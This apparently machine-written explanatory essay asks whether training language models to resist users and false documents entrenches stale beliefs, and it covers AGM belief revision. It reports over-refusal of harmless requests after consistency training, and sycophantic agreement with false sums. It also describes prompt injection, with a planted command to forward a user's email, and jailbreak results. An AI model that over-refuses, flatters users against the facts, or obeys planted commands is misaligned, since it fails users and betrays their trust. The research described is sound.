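# Does teaching AI models to doubt their sources entrench stale or mistaken beliefs?

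## Two ways to go wrong when a document contradicts a model

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and answers questions by generating text. Its answers draw on what it learned in training and on any text supplied with the question, and these sometimes conflict. Developers want a model to keep a correct answer when faced with errors, lies or mere insistence, but also to accept a sound correction. Researchers have begun to ask whether training models to hold firm makes them worse at accepting corrections.

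### What a model stores and what it reads

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights alone. The *context* is the text a model receives when it answers: the user's messages, documents, search results and the output of any software tools it calls. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a context limit of one million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or roughly 555,000 words, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists slightly more.

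Parametric knowledge stops growing when training stops. The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff in June. Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 at the time, whose cutoff was February 2025, so some customers were using a model that had missed more than a year and a half of news. Developers could keep training a finished model on new text, but they seldom do because new data can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting (*LLMLagBench*, 2025).

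The cutoff is also less precise than a single date suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and Weller (2024) estimated effective cutoffs for separate parts of the training data and found that they often fall far from the official date, partly because new web crawls contain much old material. A model's knowledge of a subject can therefore date from well before its official cutoff. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much because, as *LLMLagBench* notes, models may name too early a date and still invent events from long after their training ended.

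The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. In the notation of *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a model without retrieval computes P(y | x), the probability of an answer y given a question x, while a model with retrieval computes P(y | x, d), where d is the fetched document. The notation doesn't specify how much the model should rely on d relative to the knowledge stored in its weights.

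Suppose a model's training data ends in March 2026, when Marta Lindqvist is mayor of a town called Eastmere. In October a user asks who the mayor is, and the search system fetches an article that refers to "Mayor Daniel Osei". This is a *knowledge conflict*, in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Osei may have won an election over the summer, or the article may be a hoax, a reporter's mistake, or an old piece from an earlier term of his. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists much the same hazards for real systems: online misinformation, deliberate disinformation, noisy human input and outdated data. The weights alone give no way to distinguish a real successor from a fictitious one, because both contradict the training data.

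How much weight a model should give a contradicting document depends partly on the kind of fact in dispute. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. Who holds an office is a temporal fact, so a model should give more weight to an article about a new mayor than to one about a new boiling point for water. Augenstein considers the question of when context should overwrite parametric knowledge still underexplored. The problem also arises with real office-holders. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had to name the US president because the model would otherwise deny that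 he was president.

### Four cases

Here, saying that a model "believes" something means only that it gives that answer, or states a high probability for it, when asked. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, without assuming anything about the model's internal workings. The belief can be right or wrong, and so can the document, which makes four cases.

| | The document is right | The document is wrong |
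|---|---|---|
| **The model's belief is right** | They agree, and the model should keep its answer. | The model should keep its answer. The error is to accept a false document. |
| **The model's belief is wrong** | The model should take the document's answer. The error is to reject a true document. | Neither offers the right answer. The best reply expresses doubt or leads to a further search. |

Huang and colleagues formalize the same grid and aim to maximize the chance of a correct answer in every case except when the model and the document are both wrong. Their score averages a model's accuracy with true documents and its accuracy with false ones. A model with gaps in its knowledge cannot score 100%, because a false document cannot help it with a question it could not answer alone. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right unaided can reach 100% with true documents but at most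 60% with false ones, for an average of 80%.

A score that counts only correct answers can reasonably leave out the case where both the model and the document are wrong, but that case comes up in use. If Lindqvist has resigned and the article names the wrong successor, "I can't tell" is a better answer than either name. Anthropic asks for something close to this in its standing instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 (*Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* ["system prompt"], 2026). It tells the model to give its latest information on current office-holders, add that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search. It also tells the model to neither confirm nor deny later claims that it cannot check.

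Researchers have measured both errors, but neither measure matches its error exactly. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) defines a "parametric suppression rate" as the share of questions answered correctly without documents that a model gets wrong once retrieval is switched on. This includes errors caused by false documents, but also those caused by irrelevant, distracting ones. For the opposite error, *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures "contextual stubbornness", in which a model keeps its earlier answer although information in the context warrants a change. The benchmark treats the supplied passage as correct by definition, even though the conflicting passages are deliberately counterfactual, so a model that sticks to the real-world truth against a doctored passage scores as stubborn. This fairly tests whether a model uses its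 documents at all, but it can't distinguish a mistaken refusal to change an answer from a justified one. *Entrenchment* is narrower than contextual stubbornness because it covers only stale or mistaken beliefs that a model keeps despite evidence that should change them.

Either error is easy to eliminate by ignoring the other. A model that accepts every document never rejects a true one, but it also accepts every false one, and rejecting every document causes the opposite problem.

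### Two rates

Much of the relevant research is about how models respond to users rather than documents. *Sycophancy* means going along with a user's view beyond what the evidence supports. On matters of fact, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines it as endorsing a claim the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. Researchers usually measure it by challenging a model's answer and checking whether the model changes it.

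Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, point out that a changed answer after a challenge can be one of two quite different things. In one of their illustrations a model correctly gives Brendan Canty's occupation as musician. The user doubts this without offering a reason, and the model switches to poet. That is *unsupported yielding*: the model abandons a correct answer when someone disagrees without giving evidence. In the other illustration the model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of "Violin Concerto No. 1", receives a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto of that name, and changes its answer to Bruch. That is *warranted updating*, a revision that good evidence or a reliable source supports (Ma and colleagues call it rational updating). Each has its own rate:

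> **Yielding rate** = (initially correct answers lost to bare disagreement) ÷ (all initially correct answers)
>
> **Updating rate** = (initially wrong answers corrected by evidence) ÷ (all initially wrong answers)

The yielding rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons, and the updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate.

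Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A tester challenges the 70 correct answers by disagreeing without evidence, and the 30 wrong answers by presenting good evidence.

| Imaginary model | Yielding rate | Updating rate | Updating minus yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 70 = 0% | 0 of 30 = 0% | 0 points |
| Always changes to fit the challenge | 70 of 70 = 100% | 30 of 30 = 100% | 0 points |
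| Changes selectively | 7 of 70 = 10% | 24 of 30 = 80% | 70 points |

A test that measures only the yielding rate gives the immovable model a perfect score and ranks it above the selective model, which is plainly better. Such a test doesn't reveal that the immovable model would also keep naming Marta Lindqvist as the officeholder, however many election reports it was given. The last column, a difference that He and colleagues call selectivity, is a better measure because it is zero both for a model that never yields and for one that always does.

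*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already made this point, calling resistance to wrong answers "only one half of the picture" and warning that too much attention to it may produce models that nobody can persuade. He and colleagues compared nine earlier evaluations and found none that put an unsupported user claim and a conflicting document in the same input. Their own benchmark does. The model's original answer, the user's and the document's all differ, so the final answer shows whether the model kept its original answer, followed the user or followed the document. The gap in earlier evaluations matters because Ma and colleagues found that training models not to yield often lowers the updating rate.

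A model can do well on both rates and still be gullible. Imagine a fourth model that ignores bare disagreement but believes any document. Its yielding rate is 0%, its updating rate is 100%, and it would accept every forged article about Eastmere. Tests that use only true evidence cannot detect this problem, and Ma and colleagues say their study leaves out false and unreliable sources. Detecting it requires also measuring the share of initially correct answers that a model gives up for a false document. Anyone who reports that a model has high selectivity should also report that share.

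### Being right and having good reason

All these rates are based on *outcome*, meaning whether the model's final answer matches an answer key. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether an update is warranted depends only on the *evidence* available at the time, because the model does not have the answer key. The two standards can give different results, since credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true.

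The errors in the four-case table are errors of outcome, and deciding whether one was also a failure of judgement requires looking at the evidence the model had. Suppose a careful newspaper in Eastmere misreports the result on election night and prints a correction the next morning. A model that read the first report and named Osei gave a false answer, but it did nothing unreasonable. Suppose instead that an anonymous commenter guesses before the count that Osei will be the new mayor, the model adopts the guess as fact, and Osei wins. The model's answer turned out to be true, but it was gullible to accept the guess. Similarly, a model that rejected a single unsigned web page about Osei made an error of outcome if the page was true, yet it may have had good reason to reject it.

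Ma and colleagues avoid most of this by design. They aim unsupported challenges only at correct answers and true evidence only at wrong answers, so the two kinds of judgement nearly always agree. As a result, their tests leave out lucky guesses and credible mistakes. In their main pressure test, the user also proposes a specific wrong answer instead of just disagreeing. Atwell and colleagues would say that this proposal carries some information, because a rational agent treats another person's opinion as evidence. Some movement towards the user may then be reasonable, and the mistake is moving too far.

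Atwell and colleagues tell the two apart without needing to know the correct answers. They ask a model how probable a claim is before it sees a piece of evidence, and how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then gives the probability the model ought to reach, and they compare this with the one it states. Some models revise their probabilities too little when they receive evidence, and a user's opinion can push such a model closer to the probability Bayes' rule gives, though for the wrong reason.

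However, the method tests only whether a model's beliefs are coherent, and a coherent model can still fail to correct a mistaken belief. A model that starts out almost certain that Lindqvist is mayor can discount one article after another without breaking Bayes' rule. Judging a model's response by the evidence therefore requires judging its starting confidence too. For a fact that can change over time, that confidence should fall as more time passes since the training cutoff.

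When developers train a model to give less weight to what users and documents tell it, the only effect might be that it accepts fewer false claims. But it might also accept fewer true ones, especially corrections of its own mistakes and information about events after its training ended. Leaving the model as trusting as before would not solve the problem, because anyone who can put text in its context could then change its answers.

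## How models are trained to override what they read

False text in a model's context can make its answers much less accurate. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 26% of a set of multi-step questions correctly from its weights alone, but only 13% with false passages in its context. Yet on a similar set of questions, true passages raised its accuracy from 28% to 66%, so developers can't solve the problem by switching retrieval off.

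Users can mislead a model with much less effort. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues showed Google's Flan-PaLM models absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every one. But when the prompt claimed to come from a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. Ordinary training may contribute to this, since instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made an 8-billion-parameter model repeat users' opinions 26% more often on questions with no right answer. Wei and colleagues suspect that the tuning data doesn't distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

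Researchers have tried several kinds of training against these failures. In any of them, the model's own answer might be right every time it disagrees with a source in the training examples. If so, always keeping its first answer earns the same reward as judging the source's claim on its merits, so the training doesn't favour judging the claim.

### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

Wei and colleagues built their training examples from 17 public datasets. A dataset might label the sentence "this movie is great" as positive, which gives a true claim ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) and a false one when "not" is added. They then invented a user with a name, an age and a university post, who agrees or disagrees with the claim whether or not it is true. The model has to judge the claim correctly, and following the user's opinion doesn't help because it doesn't predict the right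 answer.

Before training, the researchers asked each model about the claims without mentioning a user and deleted every claim that the model got wrong. They reasoned that if a model doesn't know the truth, it can't learn that truth is independent of opinion and may learn to guess instead. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM rejected nearly all the false sums even when the user agreed with them, but it behaved erratically when trained without this filter. On questions of opinion, the trained models matched the user's view 5% to 10% less often. Unexpectedly, the smallest model began to agree with every false sum.

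The filter also removes every case in which the model could have learned something from the user. The user is still sometimes right, but only about claims the model already judges correctly, so whenever the two disagree, the user is wrong. The examples therefore support "anyone who disagrees with you is mistaken" as well as they support the intended lesson, that truth doesn't depend on who believes it. The imaginary user is also always a professor with a PhD in linguistics, and the prompt presents each claim as one about linguistics. In this training data, an expert's opinion on their own subject is no more accurate than a coin toss. Real linguists are more accurate than that, so a model that learned the lesson thoroughly would trust them too little.

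The arithmetic test couldn't have revealed any of this because every sum in it was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agreement with correct sums. In preliminary trials the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise a correct sum even with no user present. Scores on general benchmarks held up after training, but those benchmarks don't test how a model responds to corrections.

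### Answering as if the user had said nothing

Wei and colleagues needed to know the right answers. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, removed that requirement. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question and record its answer, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a sentence in which a user suggests that some answer, chosen at random, could be correct.
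3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered question.

The training rewards the model only for giving the same answer with the suggestion as it gave without it, and nobody checks whether that recorded answer is true.

They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo this way on 10,000 examples and then tested it with other misleading cues. For most cues, they measured how many percentage points more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt nudged it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?", they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer. They gave a control model the same amount of further training, but only on plain questions.

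| Cue in the prompt | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (the cue used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |

The resistance spread well beyond the cue used in training. The model was never trained on "Are you sure?", yet it gave in to that question about a third as often as before. This is good when a challenge offers no reason to change the answer, but developers can't assume that the effect will stay within the cases they trained on. The last row is mildly reassuring, because the training hardly reduced the model's tendency to follow arguments, and real corrections usually come with reasons. Chua and colleagues suggest that arguments,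 unlike the other cues, work by leading the model to copy flawed steps. But all the arguments in the test were wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model would still accept a good one.

Unlike the filtered examples of Wei and colleagues, this training set includes cases where the user is right and the model is wrong, and it trains the model to keep its mistake in those cases. If a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right, a random suggestion will be correct on about a quarter of the other 30. On those seven or eight questions, the training target is still the model's wrong answer. This can be defended on the grounds that a random suggestion carries no evidence, so a model that ignores it is reasoning well even when the suggestion happens to be true. That defence fails if the model goes on to treat informed suggestions the same way.

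Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their examples the user always prefers a wrong answer, so the training never includes a user who is right. They keep questions that the model gets wrong unaided and train it to stay with its own wrong answer. They list this as a difference from earlier work by Wei and colleagues, which did not enforce consistency on such questions.

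They also tried a version that acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It minimises

> average of ‖h(question with suggestion) − h(plain question)‖²

where h stands for the activations at a given layer and word position, and the average runs over all layers and over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. A quick experiment had suggested that this might work. When they overwrote the activations of a small Gemma model with those from the plain question, it avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. As a training method it reduced sycophancy about as well as the original version, and neither cost the models general knowledge.

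Irpan and colleagues claim that one advantage of consistency training is that the model writes its own targets, so developers don't have to reuse old replies that follow outdated guidelines or come from a weaker model. But the facts in those targets are no more current than the model's training data. If the method were applied to the Eastmere example, a model whose data ends in March would answer the plain question with "Marta Lindqvist". When a user adds "I think it's Daniel Osei", the training target would still be "Marta Lindqvist", even if the user is right. The published experiments mostly avoid this problem because they use science questions, logic puzzles and similar material where the right answer rarely changes. They therefore don't show what would happen with questions about current events.

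Both teams looked for signs that their models had learned to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues found no loss in general instruction-following, but accuracy fell from 52% to 45% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes. Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 68% to 3%. The model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful, partly because of how the researchers chose among training runs. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way may generalise wrongly and ignore too much information. Neither team tested whether a trained model would still accept a user's correct suggestions, so neither could have detected entrenchment.

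Irpan and colleagues compared their method with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The better reply was always the model's answer to the plain question, so these pairs also never taught the model to change its answer when challenged. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* is an exception because it trains models on challenges they should accept as well as ones they should resist.

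### Rewarding answers from memory

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* presents Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method that deals with documents instead of users. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program compares them with an answer key, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In a common form called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers the same prompt several times and the program scores each answer against the group's average. GRPO fails when a false document is so persuasive that every answer follows it. Every answer then scores zero and none beats the average, so the model learns nothing, even if it could have answered correctly from its own knowledge.

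Knowledgeable-R1 gets around this by sampling several answers to each question without the document and several with it. The program then takes the answers given without the document and computes the probability the model assigns them when the document is in its context. Training can raise or lower that probability directly, as if the model had answered from memory despite having the document.

How far training moves a probability depends on the answer's *advantage*, which says how much better it did than the answers in its comparison group:

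> advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

A *local* advantage compares answers of one kind, such as those the model gave with the document. A *global* advantage pools answers given with the document and answers from memory, so it compares the two sources of knowledge. Answers given with the document receive the sum of both advantages, while memory answers judged beside the document receive only the global one. The researchers give documents this extra term because they worry about overcorrection when a reliable document reports something new, such as a country's new capital city.

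Suppose the model gives four answers of each kind, and all four agree. The advantages then come out as follows:

| | False document, correct memory | True document, wrong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for answers that follow the document | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for answers from memory | 1 | 0 |
| Local advantage of document answers | 0 | 0 |
| Global advantage of document answers | −1 | +1 |
| Global advantage of memory answers | +1 | −1 |
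| The same after the asymmetric transformation | +1 | −β |

Ordinary GRPO uses only the local advantage, which is zero in both columns and so gives no training signal. The global advantage supplies that signal, and up to this point it treats memory and documents equally.

The last row, the *asymmetric transformation*, is the exception. It leaves a memory answer's positive advantage unchanged but multiplies a negative one by β, a number between 0.01 and 1. The program adjusts β during training and lowers it when document answers are doing better overall. In one run, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps and stayed there, so a correct answer from memory earned its full reward while a wrong one received a hundredth of the usual penalty. The researchers' reason is sensible: documents usually help, so normal penalties would gradually eliminate answers from memory and leave the model nothing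 to fall back on. But this could also entrench stale beliefs, because the model is now barely penalized for giving a stale answer despite a true document. It still has an incentive to accept true documents, since the correct document answer earns its full +1 and making that answer more likely makes others less likely, but it has less incentive to drop what it wrongly remembers.

Knowledgeable-R1 uses much better training examples than the methods aimed at users. Its main training set mixes true and false passages in equal parts, and before this training, the model could answer only around a quarter to a third of the questions without a passage. The set therefore includes many cases in which the model's memory fails and the document is right, and the model earns a reward for using the document.

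The headline result is a gain of 22.89 percentage points over GRPO when the passages are deliberately false (counterfactual). That figure is Qwen2.5-7B's average across three question sets, where the gains were 32, 33 and 3.5 points, and it counts only questions the model could already answer from memory. The average gain was about 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 13 for Qwen when all questions were counted. These are still large improvements, but a developer shouldn't expect 23 points in general.

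The paper also reports no degradation when the context is accurate. This is true compared with the untrained model, which Knowledgeable-R1 beat by 7 to 9 points on true passages, but only roughly true compared with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B trained with Knowledgeable-R1 scored about 2 points lower than with GRPO on two sets of questions and 1 point higher on the third, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 11 points lower on one set (60% against 71%). The researchers could trade some accuracy on false passages for accuracy on true ones. Doubling the weight on document answers removed the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on one set but lowered its accuracy with false passages from 37% to 33%, still far above GRPO's 20%.

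They also report results separately for the four combinations of right or wrong memory and right or wrong document, so this is the only test of these methods that could detect entrenchment. The figures are Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two sets of questions.

| | First set: GRPO | First set: Knowledgeable-R1 | Second set: GRPO | Second set: Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory right, document right | 93% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
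| Memory right, document wrong | 47% | 80% | 63% | 66% |
| **Memory wrong, document right** | **72%** | **69%** | **72%** | **73%** |
| Both wrong | 10% | 23% | 9% | 12% |

Accuracy in the third row fell by 3 points on one set and rose by 1 on the other, while the row above gained 33 points. If the training had made the model reject true documents too, accuracy in the third row should have dropped sharply. So a model can learn to resist false documents without becoming much worse at using true ones, at least on these questions.

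This result may not apply to news, for two reasons. First, "memory wrong" means only that the model failed the question without help. Often it may have had no firm answer, and filling a gap is easier than overturning a confident belief, such as that Lindqvist is mayor. The test doesn't distinguish these cases. Second, a model could do well in most of this table by treating any conflict with what it's sure of as a sign that a text is false, and that rule would lead it to reject the news from Eastmere.

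The share of false passages in training matters too. When half were false, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by 17 points on false passages in one set of questions. The lead shrank to 9 points when a quarter were false and to 3 points when one in a hundred were. The researchers take the last result as evidence that the model learns to recognise unreliable text instead of just learning that documents are often wrong. They are probably partly right, since a lead remains, but most of it disappears when false passages are rare, which suggests that the model also learns how suspicious to be in general. A developer who trains on half-false passages is preparing a model for search results that are as likely to be false as true.

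### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants from its models in a document called the Model Spec, which deliberately leaves out training recipes. The document centres on a *chain of command* that decides whose instructions win when they conflict. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by system-level rules, the developer who builds a product on the model, the user, and finally guidelines on matters such as tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness and objectivity among the defaults that a user can change only by explicit instruction. Repeated hints from a user that Osei is mayor therefore shouldn't change the model's answer, but a novelist who explicitly asks for a story in which Osei is mayor should get one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds that personalization must never override principles above the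 guideline level. Truthfulness is above that level, so ChatGPT may adapt its manner to a user but must not change the facts it gives.

The user has more authority than a web page to tell the model what to do, but an official election page is a more reliable source on who won. The Spec's revision of 18 August 2026 comes closer to addressing conflicting facts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". False and unsupported premises can call for different replies. Suppose someone asks, "Now that Osei is mayor, who is his deputy?" If the premise is false, the model should correct it. If the model has merely seen nothing to support the premise, Osei may have become mayor this summer. A model with a March cutoff and no search tool can't tell which is the case, and Anthropic's neither-confirm-nor-deny instruction covers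 such cases.

Developers' rules are firmer about instructions inside documents. An attacker can plant a line in a web page telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's email, a trick known as *prompt injection*. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an early version of OpenAI's rule, under which quoted text, attachments and tool outputs count as "untrusted data" and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI loosened this slightly in October 2025, allowing models in some cases to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided that this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

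In that rule, "untrusted" applies to commands. The model shouldn't follow commands in an ordinary newspaper, but it can believe much of what the paper reports. Suppose the article about Mayor Osei also contains a planted line telling the model to forward email. The model should ignore the command, but it can still treat the article as evidence about who is mayor. That evidence is weaker, though, because a site that hides commands for AI systems is probably also a worse source on local politics.

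Training can blur this distinction even where the written rules keep it. Irpan and colleagues use one procedure against both users' opinions and jailbreaks, teaching the model to respond as if the added text were absent. That is a reasonable goal for a disguised harmful request, but for a claim about the world it is reasonable only if the claim carries no information. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model that learned to ignore commands in web pages by ignoring the pages themselves would pass a test for prompt injection but still tell users that Marta Lindqvist is mayor.

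## When it is rational to reject a report

Training can make a model more or less willing to reject what it reads, but developers still have to decide how willing it should be. Logicians and philosophers studied this question for people and databases long before language models. Logicians mostly treat a belief as a sentence that someone either accepts or doesn't, and ask which beliefs to give up when adding a new one. Bayesians give each belief a probability and ask how much a report should change it.

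### Making room for a new belief

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, worked out how to remove a claim from a body of beliefs, or add one, while leaving the rest as intact as possible. Their initials give the dominant theory its name, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains every belief together with everything that follows logically from it. No real agent works out all those consequences, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the set as what the agent is committed to believing. Three operations change it:

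- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Suppose K contains "Marta Lindqvist is mayor" and "Eastmere has only one mayor". It then also contains "Daniel Osei is not mayor". Simply adding "Osei is mayor" would create a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the agent would end up believing everything. Revision avoids this by contracting first:

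> K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

The agent removes "Osei is not mayor" and then adds "Osei is mayor". But the other two beliefs still imply that Osei is not mayor, so the agent must also give up at least one of them, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

AGM is guided by the principle of *minimal change*, which says that an agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. To contract K, the agent considers the largest parts of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence. Some of these parts keep Lindqvist as mayor and drop the one-mayor rule, while others do the reverse. The agent selects the best parts and keeps only the beliefs that all of the selected parts share.

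*Epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, determines which parts are better than others. The most entrenched beliefs are the ones an agent would give up last, and the term doesn't imply a fault here. General laws usually rank above single facts because they explain more, so the agent keeps the one-mayor rule and gives up the belief that Lindqvist is mayor. Also, if p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, since nobody can give up q and consistently keep p. "Eastmere has a mayor" is therefore at least as entrenched as "Lindqvist is mayor of Eastmere". Only logical truths rank at the top, so an agent can in principle give up any belief about the world.

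Any AGM revision must satisfy six basic postulates. The plain-language versions below largely follow Camargo's *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026).

| Postulate | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p contains all its own consequences | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p is in K ∗ p | The agent always accepts the new information. |
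| Inclusion | K ∗ p is contained in K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond p and what follows from p and the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If not-p is not in K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent gives nothing up. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | A possible claim never leads to contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of a claim makes no difference. |

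Minimal change can preserve too many beliefs. AGM contraction also satisfies a postulate called Recovery, under which an agent who removes a belief and then adds it back regains everything lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later says that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was a novel. This happens because a belief set doesn't record why the agent holds each belief. Logicians have developed an alternative, the *belief base*, which separates beliefs the agent holds independently from those derived from them, and drops a derived belief when the beliefs supporting it are removed.

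### Refusing new information

The Success postulate requires an AGM agent to accept whatever it hears, however unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six postulates, since an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to ever believe. Booth, Fermé and colleagues likewise note in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* that an agent may need to reject information that isn't plausible enough. AGM is easier to defend as an account of what to do after deciding to accept a report, but then it doesn't cover whether to accept the report, which is the decision that matters most when a document contradicts what a model believes.

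Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, put that decision into the theory. They give the agent a set C of credible sentences and define a new operation:

> K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C
>
> K ∘ p = K if p is not in C

The agent either revises its beliefs in the normal way or leaves them unchanged. Hansson and colleagues then consider which conditions C, the set of credible claims, should meet. If a claim is credible, whatever it implies should be credible too. If "p or q" is credible, at least one of p and q should be. No contradiction should be credible. But two claims can each be credible without being credible together. Before the votes in Eastmere have been counted, "Osei won" and "Osei lost" are each credible, but nobody should believe both.

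Hansson and colleagues prove that if an agent has consistent beliefs and its C meets these conditions, it behaves exactly as if it had a fixed set of *core beliefs* and rejected every report that contradicted the core. The logic places no limit on what the core contains. It may be harmless, containing only logical truths or well-tested science. But if "Lindqvist is mayor" is in the core, the agent will reject every report of a successor and still satisfy all the postulates. In one of their constructions, factual beliefs as well as logical truths can rank at the top of the entrenchment ordering.

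All-or-nothing rejection also discards believable claims. In an example from Hansson and colleagues, an agent would reject a report of a living dinosaur in Australia but could believe that a tree species from the dinosaurs' time still grows there. If one report contains both claims, the agent rejects the whole report and learns nothing about the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant called *selective revision*, in which the agent can accept just part of what it hears.

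Another variant works better for beliefs about who holds an office. *Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle level of credibility. When a report at that level contradicts a belief, the agent gives up the belief but doesn't accept the report. A model that read one unsigned web page calling Osei the mayor could then stop asserting that Lindqvist is mayor without asserting that Osei is. It could reply "I can't tell", which isn't an option when the only choices are the old answer and the new one.

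Weak evidence can't accumulate in any of these theories. If p isn't in C, a report of p leaves K unchanged, so the agent responds to the hundredth report just as it did to the first. One could let C change as reports come in, but that requires a way to count them and weigh their sources, which probability provides.

### Was the belief wrong, or did the world change?

AGM assumes that the old belief and the new report describe the same situation. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argue in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that this assumption holds for only some changes of belief. They use *revision* for taking in new information about a world that hasn't changed, and *update* for recording a change in the world. Raising an employee's recorded salary by 5% is an update, because the old figure was right until the raise.

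The difference affects what an agent may conclude. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone says that there is a book on the table, the agent should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone says that a book has *since been put* on the table, the logical content is still that there is a book on the table, but the agent shouldn't rule out the magazine, which may have been there all along.

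One remedy is to attach a time to every belief. "Lindqvist was mayor in March" and "Osei is mayor in October" don't contradict each other, so a model can accept the second without giving up the first. But if a reliable source says that Osei was already mayor in March, the model's training data was wrong or the model learned it badly, and it has some reason to doubt other things it learned about Eastmere. Many apparent knowledge conflicts are harmless, like the first example, but a model that stores "Lindqvist is mayor" without a date will mistake ordinary news for a contradiction of what it learned.

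Readers still need judgement when reports are dated. An article that mentions "Mayor Osei" in passing may not give the date he took office, so the reader can't tell whether it calls for an update or a revision. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. The report could also be false. A later date leaves time for a new mayor to have taken office, but how likely that is depends on how often the office changes hands.

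### How far one report should move a belief

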